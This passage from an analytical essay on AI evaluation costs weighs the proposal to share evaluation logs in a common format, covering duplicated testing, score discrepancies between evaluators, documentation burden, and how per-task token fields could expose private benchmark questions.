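The coalition argues for a common format mainly because evaluators keep paying for the same tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer pays for a set of agent tests, an academic group pays to reproduce some of them, an auditor pays to rerun them on the models it cares about, and a journalist pays to check a few results. If the developer published its logs in a shared format, the others could start from those. A group studying PaperBench could then spend its $9,500 on new variations of the tasks instead of repeating the standard test.

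Published logs already save researchers money. Srinivasan and Menzies used logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for their study instead of repeating SWE-bench runs that had cost about $5,400.

The article also predicts that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. Its figures for agents don't support this, because using each result twice halves the cost, while testing on a well-chosen subset of tasks cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The prediction is more plausible for benchmarks that require the system to train new models, because the article identifies no general way to shorten those.

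It is also unclear how much testing is duplicated. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. This doesn't show that duplication is rare, because many repeated tests may never be made public. Nobody seems to have measured duplication, so any estimate of the total saving is a guess.

Some repeated tests are worth paying for because they reveal mistakes. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold for a warning. Meta's LLaMA 65B once scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because two groups used different testing software. If the second group had reused the first group's result, nobody would have noticed the problem.

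Batzner and colleagues found errors by combining shared logs with new runs. They repeated 14 of HELM's benchmarks with three models and compared the answers one by one. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers, some of which scored points. Finding the cause required both the published logs and paying to run the test again.

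Sharing seems most useful for research that builds on existing results. An auditor or journalist checking a developer's claim still has to rerun at least a sample of the tasks.

### Extra work and exposed questions

Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier documentation forms, partly because filling them in duplicates other work. Reporting token counts should add little work, because the converters for HELM and Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, already extract token counts and response times from logs. An evaluator would only need to save the price list and note what the total excludes. Development costs and staff time take more effort to record, so it is reasonable to ask for them only when a claim depends on them, as Emadi proposes.

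Every Eval Ever puts token counts in the per-task file, which unnecessarily increases the risk of exposing a benchmark's questions. Each entry in that file must also include the input the model received, and an entry for an agent must include the whole conversation. An evaluator with private questions therefore can't use the standard fields for token counts without publishing those questions. Contributors can correct or retract a record after the database accepts it, but they can't delete it.

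The coalition could fix this by adding optional fields to the main record for total token counts, prices and the date of those prices. Evaluators could then publish the cost of a run without revealing any questions.
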